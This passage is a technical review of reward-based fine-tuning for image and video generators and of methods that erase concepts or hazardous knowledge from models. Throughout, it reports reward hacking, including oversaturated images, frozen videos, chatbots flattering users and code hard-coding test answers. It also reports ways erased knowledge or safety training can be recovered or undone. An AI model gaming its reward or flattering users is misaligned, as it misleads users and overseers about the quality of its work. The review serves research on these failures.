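Here v is the velocity the network predicts, dw is random noise, and σₜ sets the strength of that noise. Time t runs from 1, where the picture is pure noise, to 0, where it is finished. In these models, xₜ + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture. The correction removes a little more of that noise than usual to offset the fresh noise. Each picture now takes a random path, but the distribution of pictures at each noise level stays the same. It stays exactly the same only with an ideal network and infinitely small steps.

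The random steps give GRPO the probabilities it needs and make the KL penalty easy to calculate. In terms of velocities, the penalty for a step of length Δt is:

KL = (Δt / 2) × (σₜ(1 − t) / 2t + 1/σₜ)² × ‖v − v_ref‖²

Here v_ref is the velocity that the original network predicts for the same noisy image.

Generating the training images takes the most computation. Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps in training and kept the full 40 for testing. The 10-step images are rougher but can still be ranked by reward, and training ran more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. They also had to tune the amount of fresh noise. Too little slowed the improvement in reward, and too much made the images so poor that the reward fell to zero.

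Some parts of the text method still fit badly. GRPO-Guard's developers found that the average ratio drifts below 1 during Flow-GRPO training, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers. The clipping range is centred on 1, so it no longer restrains updates properly, and GRPO-Guard re-centres it.

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, do without probabilities altogether. They generate images, score them, add noise to the finished images and minimise:

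r × ‖v − v_target‖² + β × ‖v − v_anchor‖²

The target velocity is the one that leads back to the generated image. A positive r pulls the network towards it, and a negative r pushes the network away. The second term keeps the network close to an anchor, such as the original model, as the KL penalty does in GRPO. This method works with fast deterministic samplers because it needs only the finished images. Liu, He and Li report that a closely related method, DiffusionNFT, is 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. These later methods still reinforce the better outputs, as GRPO does, but drop much of what Flow-GRPO added to imitate a language model.

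### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks. The first used GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The reward for counting is 1 minus the relative error, so a picture with three giraffes instead of four scores 0.75. The second task was to write a given text on a sign, and the reward depended on the number of wrong characters. The third was to produce images that people prefer, with PickScore as the reward.

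The model's GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, above GPT-4o's 84%. Its text-rendering accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. Some of the improvement carried over to harder prompts. After training on prompts with two to four objects, the model drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

Gains on GenEval are hard to compare between papers because the baseline score depends on the sampler. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) switched off classifier-free guidance, and the same untuned model scored 20%. Their method raised the score to 98%, still without guidance, so part of the gain may be improvement that guidance would have provided.

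Liu and colleagues repeated each run without the KL penalty. They then measured quality on a separate set of prompts with several automatic scores, including ImageReward and DeQA, which rates image quality.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the training task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
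| Text rendering | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the model did equally well at the GenEval and text rendering tasks, but its pictures became much worse. With PickScore, the quality scores held up but diversity collapsed, and different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures in a single style. The table does not show this, because each score rates one picture at a time. With the penalty, training took longer but the pictures stayed varied. Liu and colleagues conclude that "very little reward hacking occurred", though they acknowledge it still happens on certain prompts.

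### What four rewards did to Janus-Pro

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They trained Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps under four reward set-ups and tracked a range of other scores during training.

One set-up trained the image generator with HPS, a reward model trained on human preferences between images. The generator first produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then oversaturated and unrealistic pictures, and it became worse at including the right objects. Its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. A second set-up used Grounding DINO, an object detector, and a third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Both led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism.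 Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier, but the colours were still oversaturated.

All four set-ups produced distorted objects, including misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards did not prevent this, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one flawed and one sound picture for the same prompt. They then measured the share of pairs in which each reward scored the sound picture higher, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.50.

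| Reward | Accuracy at spotting the flawed image | Used to check for hacking in Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | Yes |
| DeQA | 0.51 | Yes |
| HPS | 0.53 | No |
| ORM | 0.56 | No |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | No |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | Yes |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | Yes |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | No |

The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, because it still recognizes a chair with a twisted leg as a chair. As a remedy, Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward. They ask an open vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws, and use the probability that it answers "no" as the score. They refined the wording of the question with an automatic procedure, using about 200 labelled images.

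The table also weakens the evidence for Flow-GRPO's favourable result. Two of the four quality scores used for that result distinguished flawed pictures from sound ones no better than chance, and the other two were right only about two-thirds of the time. Flow-GRPO may have caused few distortions, but these scores would probably have missed many of those it did cause. The test pairs don't show how well the scores would detect the particular flaws of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

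Hong and colleagues' evidence has limits too. Their ArtifactReward scores did not rise meaningfully during training with the existing rewards, which shows that those rewards failed to remove distortions, but the distortions may have been there from the start. GPT-4o also judged the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro more realistic after HPS training (0.45, up from 0.36), though it judged the 7-billion-parameter version less realistic (0.47, down from 0.55). A weak model may gain more from an imperfect reward than it loses to hacking. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism to 0.58 in the small model and 0.66 in the large one but lowered aesthetic scores somewhat.

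### Separating the reward from the generator

Janus-Pro generates images token by token, but the colour problem also occurs in flow models. Wang and colleagues found that training these models on the second version of HPS led to oversaturated pictures, while UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark ones. The problems seen with object-detector rewards also recur. When Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on GenEval alone, it drew the right objects but simplified or omitted the background. Similar rewards led to similar problems in both generation methods, which suggests that the rewards are responsible.

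Other flaws seem tied to denoising. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty eventually produced grid-like patterns that faded in and out during training. It also attributes a style drift to the method's noisy updates. Liu, He and Li describe another study that traces some hacking to the random sampler, which can leave noise in the image that a reward model scores as fine texture. Janus-Pro cannot fail this way because it has no such sampler.

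Reinforcement fine-tuning can also undo safety training. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found this in fifteen language models and a safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1.

### Overoptimization in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured reward hacking in text several years before Flow-GRPO. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies using its "gold" scores, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. The gold score rose and then fell, even as the score from the smaller reward model kept rising.

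They expressed the change in the gold score through d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, the formula is:

R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning it is:

R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly overoptimization counteracts it. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n sampling would reach its highest gold score at d = 2. The KL divergence there is 4, equivalent to keeping the best of about 150 replies. The gain would fall to zero at d = 4. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

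These laws did not specify how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among replies, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. While K is smaller than the logarithm, the limit grows with the square root of K, which matches the early part of Gao's curves. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more drift risks overoptimization without raising the limit. A developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by only about 40%.

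Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, and the predicted dependence on M fitted the results closely. For the smallest reward models, a formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well. They selected or reweighted replies from a fixed pool rather than training a model by reinforcement learning, which can also find replies that the original model would almost never produce. The derivation doesn't depend on the output being text, so a similar limit may hold for images, but the experiments covered only text.

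A chatbot optimized strongly against a reward model pads its answers and flatters the user, much as an image generator trained on HPS oversaturates its colours. People often prefer a fuller answer to a curt one and an agreeable tone to a hostile one, and reward models learn both preferences. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

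For mathematics and programming, developers can avoid learned rewards by checking the final answer or running tests on the code. Hong and colleagues argue that image generation usually lacks such checks. GenEval and text rendering are partial exceptions, but Liang and colleagues found that hacking was typically worse with these rewards than with learned preferences. These rewards check only a small part of what makes a good picture, such as whether it shows the right number of giraffes, whereas a correct answer is most of what someone wants from a calculation. Narrow tests cause a similar problem for code, because a program can pass them by hard-coding the expected answers.

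Liang and colleagues got richer scenes by adding HPS to GenEval. This delayed the hacking, but shortcuts could still dominate in long runs, so they recommend stopping training early. The added reward also slowed progress on GenEval. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 98% on GenEval when trained on that reward alone and 92% when trained on three rewards at once.

### Does a KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues found no benefit from a KL penalty over stopping training early. For a given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Liu and colleagues found that a penalised model eventually reached nearly the same task score as an unpenalised one and made better pictures. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to support the conclusion that the penalty works for images but not for text.

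The two studies differ partly in what they measured. Gao trained smaller reward models to predict the gold score and measured how far the two diverged. In Flow-GRPO, the GenEval reward did not score backgrounds or style, and the researchers measured those qualities separately. A penalty can preserve them without lowering the reward much. Gao's gold score also rated each reply on its own, so it could not have detected a loss of diversity like the one seen with PickScore.

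The training also differed. Gao and colleagues mostly used default settings and warned that their result might be particularly sensitive to those settings. PPO also limits how far the model moves in each update, which slows drift even without an explicit penalty. Flow-GRPO adjusted the penalty's strength to keep the divergence small and nearly constant. This divergence is a sum over denoising steps, so its values are not comparable with those for text.

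Studies of image models alone also disagree about the penalty. Liang and colleagues found that it mainly slowed training. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, the images showed similar signs of hacking, which is close to Gao's result. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), however, reports that a moderate penalty reduced early hacking in the image model FLUX.2 klein and improved its final GenEval2 score, without lowering any of the other rewards by the end of training. The difference probably depends on the reward and the strength of the penalty.

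The usual penalty is also weak at preserving diversity, because it averages over the tuned model's own outputs. If a model stops making half of the pictures it used to make and keeps the rest in their original proportions, its KL divergence from the original is only log 2, or 0.69. Liu, He and Li describe a method called DDRL that averages over real training data instead, so the penalty becomes very large if the model can no longer produce some of that data. Its developers tested it with more than a million hours of GPU time and 10,000 human evaluations.

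### Videos that stop moving

A video reward has to assess movement and consistency as well as the quality of each frame. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes VideoReward, which learns from human comparisons of clips and separately scores visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. Other rewards target consistency. Liu, He and Li report that Identity-GRPO, which rewards a model for keeping people recognisable throughout a clip, improved identity consistency by 18.9%.

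Choi and colleagues found that rewards for quality and human preference can favour nearly static videos. A face is easiest to keep consistent when it doesn't move, and a motionless clip has no jerky movements or warped limbs to lower its score. After training on VideoAlign, a learned video reward, their model scored 2.78 on Dynamic Degree, a measure of how many clips contain substantial motion. The untuned model scored 54.17 without guidance. Adding a reward based on optical flow, which tracks how points move from frame to frame, restored the motion and improved the overall benchmark score.

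Image rewards can cause the same problem. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) reports that training a model that generates video in sequence, with ImageReward scoring randomly chosen frames, lowered the motion score by more than 10 percentage points. ImageReward scores one frame at a time, so it cannot tell a moving subject from a still one. The paper compares this with scoring only the last frame, which puts no direct pressure on earlier frames to look good as stills.

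A reward for the amount of motion can also be gamed, because shaking the whole picture counts as motion. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) trains a reward to reject clips with frozen frames and clips with artificial jitter. In one test, the comparison rewards favoured versions with suppressed motion in 76% to 98% of cases, while the new reward never did. It also detected three kinds of freezing or slowing absent from its training data, at rates of 91% to 100%. Tuning a video-editing model with a composite of other rewards reduced motion by 61%, while tuning with the new reward increased it by 1%. The new reward's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings of quality, so it is still far from a full substitute for human judgement.

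Some developers check videos against simulated physics. Liu, He and Li describe PhysRVG, which simulates rigid objects such as bouncing balls and penalises a video when its objects depart from the simulated paths. They argue that this reward resists hacking because a model cannot game physical laws. However, the software must extract the paths from the video, and it can make mistakes. The check also covers only the objects it simulates, much as GenEval covers only the objects it counts.

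*PhyMotion* (2026) scores human movement with a three-dimensional model of the body. Its developers report that actions were more complete after training and pacing was largely unchanged, but in isolated cases the generator still suppressed motion or replaced a difficult action with a simpler one. The reward also does not measure how people handle objects, so a person can move realistically while the object they are holding behaves impossibly.

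## Removing a concept from a trained model

Concept removal changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen subject, such as nudity, a living painter's style or the details of dangerous viruses. Researchers call it concept erasure in image models and unlearning in language models. It appeals most to developers who release their models' weights, because anyone who runs the model themselves can delete a separate filter. One of the best-known methods was developed for image generators, and members of the same research group later adapted it for language models.

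### Training an image model to steer away

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). They begin with a distribution in which a picture x becomes less likely the better it matches the unwanted concept c:

p_new(x) ∝ p_ref(x) / p_ref(c | x)^η

Here p_ref is the original model, p_ref(c | x) is the probability that picture x shows the concept, and η sets the strength of the removal. Suppose the original model is equally likely to generate two pictures, which show the concept with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1. With η at 1, the second picture becomes eight times as likely as the first.

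A denoiser doesn't need these probabilities themselves. It needs only the direction in which the log-probability of a noisy picture rises fastest, and its noise prediction supplies that. Bayes' rule then turns the formula into a target for the noise prediction:

target = ε_ref(xₜ, ∅) − η × [ε_ref(xₜ, c) − ε_ref(xₜ, ∅)]

This is classifier-free guidance with a negative weight. If the original network predicts 0.2 for some entry without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh", the target at η = 1 is −0.1. Training minimises the squared distance between this target and the new network's prediction, a loss that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full:

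L = ‖ε_θ(xₜ, c) − target‖²

Users could already steer a model away from a subject during generation, but anyone could skip that step. ESD builds the steering into the weights. It needs no image dataset, because the model being trained generates a partly denoised picture from the concept's name, and a frozen copy of the original model supplies both parts of the training target. Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with one picture per step, whereas retraining Stable Diffusion on filtered data had taken 150,000 GPU-hours.

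The result depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and barely affects other painters' styles. ESD-u changes the remaining layers and weakens the concept even when the prompt doesn't name it. This makes it suitable for removing nudity, since many prompts that produce nude images never mention nudity. However, when ESD-u is used to remove Van Gogh's style, it also removes some of his features from other painters' styles.

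*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found the original version of ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a flow sampler. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version adapted to flow models. It replaces the noise prediction with the velocity, the same change used to adapt Diffusion-DPO to flow models, and also suppresses the network's attention to the words that name the concept.

### From noise predictions to next tokens

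Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, applied the same idea to text and called the method Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). A language model can act as a rough classifier of text. If a passage becomes more likely when the words "written by an expert in bioweapons" precede it, the model in effect rates it as expert writing. ELM uses one such context for the unwanted knowledge, c⁻, and another for its absence, c⁺, such as a text by a novice. The new probability of each token is:

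p_new(token | text) ∝ p(token | text) × [p(token | c⁺, text) / p(token | c⁻, text)]^η

In logarithms, and leaving out a constant, this becomes:

log p_new = log p(token | text) − η × [log p(token | c⁻, text) − log p(token | c⁺, text)]

If c⁺ were an empty context, this would be ESD's formula with log-probabilities in place of noise predictions.

Suppose a sentence about viruses can continue with only two tokens, a technical term or a vague word, and η is 1.

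| | Technical term | Vague word |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability after the expert context | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability after the novice context | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Novice divided by expert | 0.5 | 3 |
| Original probability times this ratio | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| New probability, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The edited model should therefore choose the vague word four times out of five.

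ELM trains small add-on matrices in a few early layers of the network to reproduce these probabilities on documents about the unwanted subject. A second loss term keeps the model's original predictions on other text. A third term, for fluency, trains the model on continuations generated with the modified probabilities.

Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge, where random guessing would get 25% right. They used MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, to check what other knowledge the model had lost. To test fluency, they had the edited model write about the removed subject and measured the text's perplexity, which is higher when a different language model predicts the text less well.

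| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B with ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Zephyr-7B with ELM, no fluency term | 27.6% | 26.4% | 55.7% | 29.8 |
| Llama3-70B, original | 82.4% | 54.8% | 77.7% | 2.8 |
| Llama3-70B with ELM, no fluency term | 32.1% | 28.0% | 75.7% | 4.3 |

ELM brought both hazardous-knowledge scores close to chance and lowered the MMLU score by about two points. The second loss term, which preserves other knowledge, was essential. Without it, Zephyr-7B fell to 24.3% on biosecurity but also to 23.6% on MMLU, so it had lost nearly all the general knowledge that MMLU tests.

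### Why a small language model produced gibberish

Without the fluency term, Zephyr-7B still lost the hazardous knowledge but wrote gibberish when asked about it. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B stayed fluent without the term. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models distinguish the two kinds of text more precisely.

This precision probably matters more because the edit is so strong. ELM sets η to 500, which greatly magnifies small errors in the ratio. Suppose a suitable word has a ratio of 3, and a nonsensical word has a ratio of 3.1 because of a slight model error. The error hardly matters at η = 1, but at η = 500 it multiplies the nonsensical word's odds by about 13 million.

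ESD and ELM also use different training data. ESD trains on partly denoised images that the network itself generated, so its training inputs resemble the ones it will get when generating images. ELM's main loss uses human-written documents. Once the edited model produces an odd token, it can't change that token and has to continue a text unlike those documents. ELM's fluency term trains the model to continue such text.

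During fluency training, Gandikota and colleagues insert a sentence that calls the subject harmful and suggests a more pleasant topic. In one of their examples, the edited model responded to a question about two virus families and vaccine development by rambling and then calling the subject too dangerous. The small model therefore learns something close to a refusal as well as losing knowledge. This can't be the only cause of the low scores, because the larger models reached similar scores without it.

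After a concept is removed, an image model can produce normal-looking output more easily than a language model can. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model still draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters. So if ESD makes a prompt meaningless to the model, the user still gets a normal-looking picture.

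### Removing concepts from images made of tokens

Janus-Pro helps separate the effect of text from the effect of generating token by token. In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) began by applying ESD directly to the model, training on randomly chosen image tokens. The images lost local coherence, and removing "nudity" did not change what the model generated for prompts containing "naked".

Fan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, most of the tokens in a picture have nothing to do with the unwanted concept, so changing them does damage without removing the concept. Second, Janus-Pro reads the prompt with a full language model, which separates related words more finely than the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion. When the effect of one word is removed, its synonyms still produce the concept.

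Erasure Autoregressive Model (EAR) keeps ESD's target but replaces the empty prompt with a matched one that has a harmless subject in place of the concept. Several chatbots wrote the prompt pairs, and image classifiers filtered out pairs that didn't produce the intended difference. EAR adds up the loss over a window of neighbouring tokens before each weight update and ignores windows with a small loss. The best window size was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style.

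| Concept | Concept present before | Concept present after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 58% | 25% | 25.4 | 50.4 |
| Church | 100% | 11% | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Van Gogh | 100% | 8% | 25.4 | 32.3 |

Fan and colleagues found that removing the concept of nudity from a model doubled its Fréchet inception distance (FID), even on ordinary captions. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better.

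The nudity results are also hard to interpret. The test prompts used indirect language, and for many of them Janus-Pro produced nearly the same picture, a blue sky above a dark silhouette, both before and after the edit. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model produces this picture when it fails to interpret a prompt, so some of the safe results may not be due to the edit.

EAR, which works on an image generator, and ELM, which works on language models, both needed extra measures to keep the output coherent. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from generating token by token. A capable enough network can overcome it, as the larger language models did, but Fan and colleagues tested EAR only on the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro.

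### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not get around ESD even with access to the weights. Lu and colleagues tested this kind of claim on ESD and other methods. They distinguish two ways a removal might work. In avoidance, the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model can still draw it. In destruction, the prompt still guides the model in the same direction, but the model has become unlikely to produce the concept at all and draws something similar instead.

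They removed ten kinds of object and three painting styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and used four kinds of probe to look for what remained:

- An automated search looks for an unusual input that brings the concept back.
- Visual context gives the edited model part of a picture of the concept, or a picture that the original model has begun, and lets it finish the rest.
- Extra noise during generation lets the model wander away from its usual path.
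- Tracing follows what the model draws in place of the concept as the edit gets stronger.

The results below cover six methods. UCE edits the cross-attention weights with a single formula. The task-vector method trains the model to be better at the concept, then subtracts the resulting weight change. STEREO searches for inputs that restore the concept and trains against them. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at the concept. Each figure is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the requested concept, so lower is better in every row except the last.

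| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Task vector | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Search for an input | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Finishing the original model's picture | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 3.2 |
| Extra noise | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

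All six methods appear to work with ordinary prompts. The probe results indicate that UCE and both versions of ESD work by avoidance, and gradient ascent by destruction. Tracing supports the same distinction. As gradient ascent gets stronger, the model settles on one consistent replacement, while ESD leads to varied pictures like those the model generates without a prompt.

A model trained with ESD can still draw the concept it was trained to remove. ESD starts from a formula that makes pictures of the concept less likely, but its training loss changes the model's prediction only when the prompt names the concept. The loss doesn't directly reduce the model's ability to draw the concept in response to anything else.

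STEREO and the task-vector method don't fit neatly into either group. Both resisted the search, but STEREO often completed a picture that the original model had begun, and the task-vector method filled in a recognisable *Starry Night* when part of the painting was missing. Lu and colleagues also found individual cases in which extra noise brought back a church that the searches had failed to recover after gradient ascent or STEREO, so a model that passes one probe may fail another.

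The probes can also overstate what remains. In the third row of the table, the original model had already done 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and early steps determine much of a picture's layout. The extra-noise test generates several pictures and keeps the one closest to the concept, which gives it more chances than an ordinary prompt. But these effects don't easily explain the large differences between methods, since every method went through the same tests.

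### Asking a language model what it still knows

A classifier can check a picture for a church in one pass. A single reply can't show whether a language model has a piece of knowledge, so researchers have to test it with several questions. A model may give a vague answer because it lacks the knowledge or because it was trained to avoid the subject.

The WhoIsHarryPotter method trained Llama-2-7B to write fluent text as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. When Gandikota and colleagues gave the edited model multiple-choice questions about the books, it scored 58.6%, compared with 66.4% for the original. A model edited with ELM scored 38.3%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. WhoIsHarryPotter had mostly trained the model to avoid the subject, much as ESD does with images.

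Multiple-choice questions help because they prevent off-topic answers. But with four options, a model that can no longer answer anything also scores 25%, so a general test such as MMLU has to accompany them. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model could still explain a procedure in its own words.

Gandikota and colleagues therefore also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the activations in each layer. After ELM, the classifiers did little better than chance. They also ran automated searches for strings of tokens that would make the model discuss the removed subject. The searches succeeded on the original model within 200 steps but failed on the ELM model even after more than 5,000.

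By these tests, ELM seems to come closer than ESD to destroying the concept, even though the two share a formula. One reason may be that ELM changes the model's predictions on whole documents about the subject, whatever words introduce them, while ESD trains only on the concept's name. But the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. For example, the searches on image models could optimise the vectors that represent a prompt, which allow finer changes than the ordinary tokens used on ELM.

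Testing whether an image generator has lost a concept can also be hard, because a prompt can produce the concept without naming it. A prompt about a jockey at a racetrack can produce a horse, so a test that uses only the word "horse" misses many prompts that could still produce one.

### Recovery through further training

People who download an open image model often train it further to draw a particular person, product or style. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, show that this ordinary fine-tuning can weaken or even reverse the removal of a concept. They propose judging removals by "erasure persistence" as well as by whether the removal works at first and whether the model keeps its other abilities.

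Their explanation concerns attention heads, the units within an attention layer that combine information from different places. Some heads keep nearly the same outputs when users fine-tune the original model on new subjects. Li and colleagues found that when users fine-tune an edited model, the outputs of these stable heads end up closer to the original model's than those of other heads, so a removal that depends on changing the stable heads is fragile. Their method, SHACE, identifies these heads in advance, leaves them unchanged, and removes the concept by changing other parts of the network. In their experiments, this made the concept harder to recover under several kinds of fine-tuning.

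Retraining a language model can partly restore knowledge that was removed. Gandikota and colleagues retrained an ELM-edited Zephyr-7B on the texts they had used for the removal. Its biosecurity score rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering 36% of the drop from the original 64.4%. Its cybersecurity score rose only from 27.2% to 29.4%, recovering 13% of the drop.

These figures don't show that removal lasts longer in text than in images, because the two tests retrain on different data. The language model was retrained on documents about the removed subject, so some of the gain may be new learning. Li and colleagues study fine-tuning on pictures unrelated to the removed concept. If the concept returns, the edited model must have kept most of what it needs to draw it. An equivalent test for ELM would retrain the model on unrelated text and then ask the hazardous questions again.

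Reinforcement fine-tuning can also undo safety training in both language and image models.

### Damage to related concepts

In Lu's results, the methods that best resisted the probes also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny et al., September 2026) argues that some damage is unavoidable because related concepts share internal representations.

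They recorded the activations in one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for many prompts that produce dogs, which gives a region of points for "dog". The entanglement coefficient κ is the share of this region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts. Their estimates are 0.89 for dogs, which overlap with puppies and labradors, and 0.27 for castles. They then prove a lower limit on how far a removal shifts the activations of other concepts on average:

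average shift ≥ κ × (1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the removed concept. L limits how quickly a concept's probability can change as the activations move. To stop a model from drawing dogs, an edit has to move the activations that produce them, most of which also produce puppies. If κ is above zero, no method can remove the concept completely without affecting some other concept.

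The proof depends on strong assumptions. The most demanding is a regularity assumption that Wang and colleagues add to connect the overlap, κ, to the average shift. κ is a share of the dog region, while the average covers prompts for all other concepts, most of which may have nothing to do with dogs. If the list of unrelated concepts is long, the average shift could be much smaller than the formula implies, even if prompts for puppies were badly affected.

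Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods for removing concepts, using dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. They measured how often a direct prompt no longer produced the concept, and how well the model still drew related concepts compared with the original. On average, no method exceeded both 90% removal and 80% preservation. STEREO removed the concept in 99.8% of cases but kept only 18% of the original performance on related concepts. UCE kept 88.6% but removed the concept in only 80.6% of cases. TRUST, which edits only selected neurons, came closest to both thresholds, with 94.2% removal and 76.4% preservation.

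The damage also grew with the overlap. After STEREO, the model kept 32% of its performance on the neighbours of castles and under 2% on the neighbours of dogs. The average shift in the neighbours' activations was 3.4 times as large for dogs as for castles, and κ was 3.3 times as large. However, four of the five concepts are animals with similar κ values, so much of this trend depends on castles. When Wang and colleagues tested four methods on five more concepts, average preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as κ rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

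κ also depends on where and when it is measured. For castles it is 0.27 halfway through denoising and 0.77 at an earlier step, although the ranking of concepts stays much the same. Wang and colleagues could not measure κ reliably on the flow model FLUX, but ESD did similar harm. Performance fell to 36–41% of the original on related concepts and stayed above 95% on unrelated ones.

Wang and colleagues studied only objects, so the size of the effect for nudity or a person's likeness is unknown. The problem is milder in text, where ELM slightly lowered scores on harmless subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Gandikota and colleagues name deeply connected knowledge as the method's most significant challenge. A developer who removes hazardous biology but wants the model to keep tutoring medical students could compare its scores on neighbouring subjects with the original model's.

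### What the edited weights reveal

Removing a concept can also reveal what the developer wanted to hide. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that comparing the edited weights with the public original can identify which concepts were removed and how many. The comparison takes seconds and requires no generated images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified the exact set of removed concepts for every model edited with nine of the twelve removal methods tested, and for at least 94% of models in nearly every remaining case.

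The finding matters most for privacy. Suppose a company removes several people's faces from a model at their request. The edited model reveals who made the request, while the public original, which can still generate their faces along with thousands of others, does not. The edited model also gives anyone who wants to restore removed material a list of targets to start with.

Comparing the two sets of weights reveals the removed concept only if both sets are public and the concept is in the list of candidate words, so a company that offers its model only through a website is not exposed. Deng and colleagues tested image and video models. ELM also changes a model's weights, but no one has tested whether those changes identify the removed concept as clearly.

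### Removing concepts from video generators

There is much less research on concept removal in video models than in image models, but removal leaves detectable traces in both. Deng and colleagues tested two removal methods, VideoEraser and one based on low-rank refusal vectors, on the open video models CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.1. They identified the exact set of removed concepts for every edited model in all settings but one. When VideoEraser was used to remove three concepts together from Wan2.1, they succeeded for 90% of the models.

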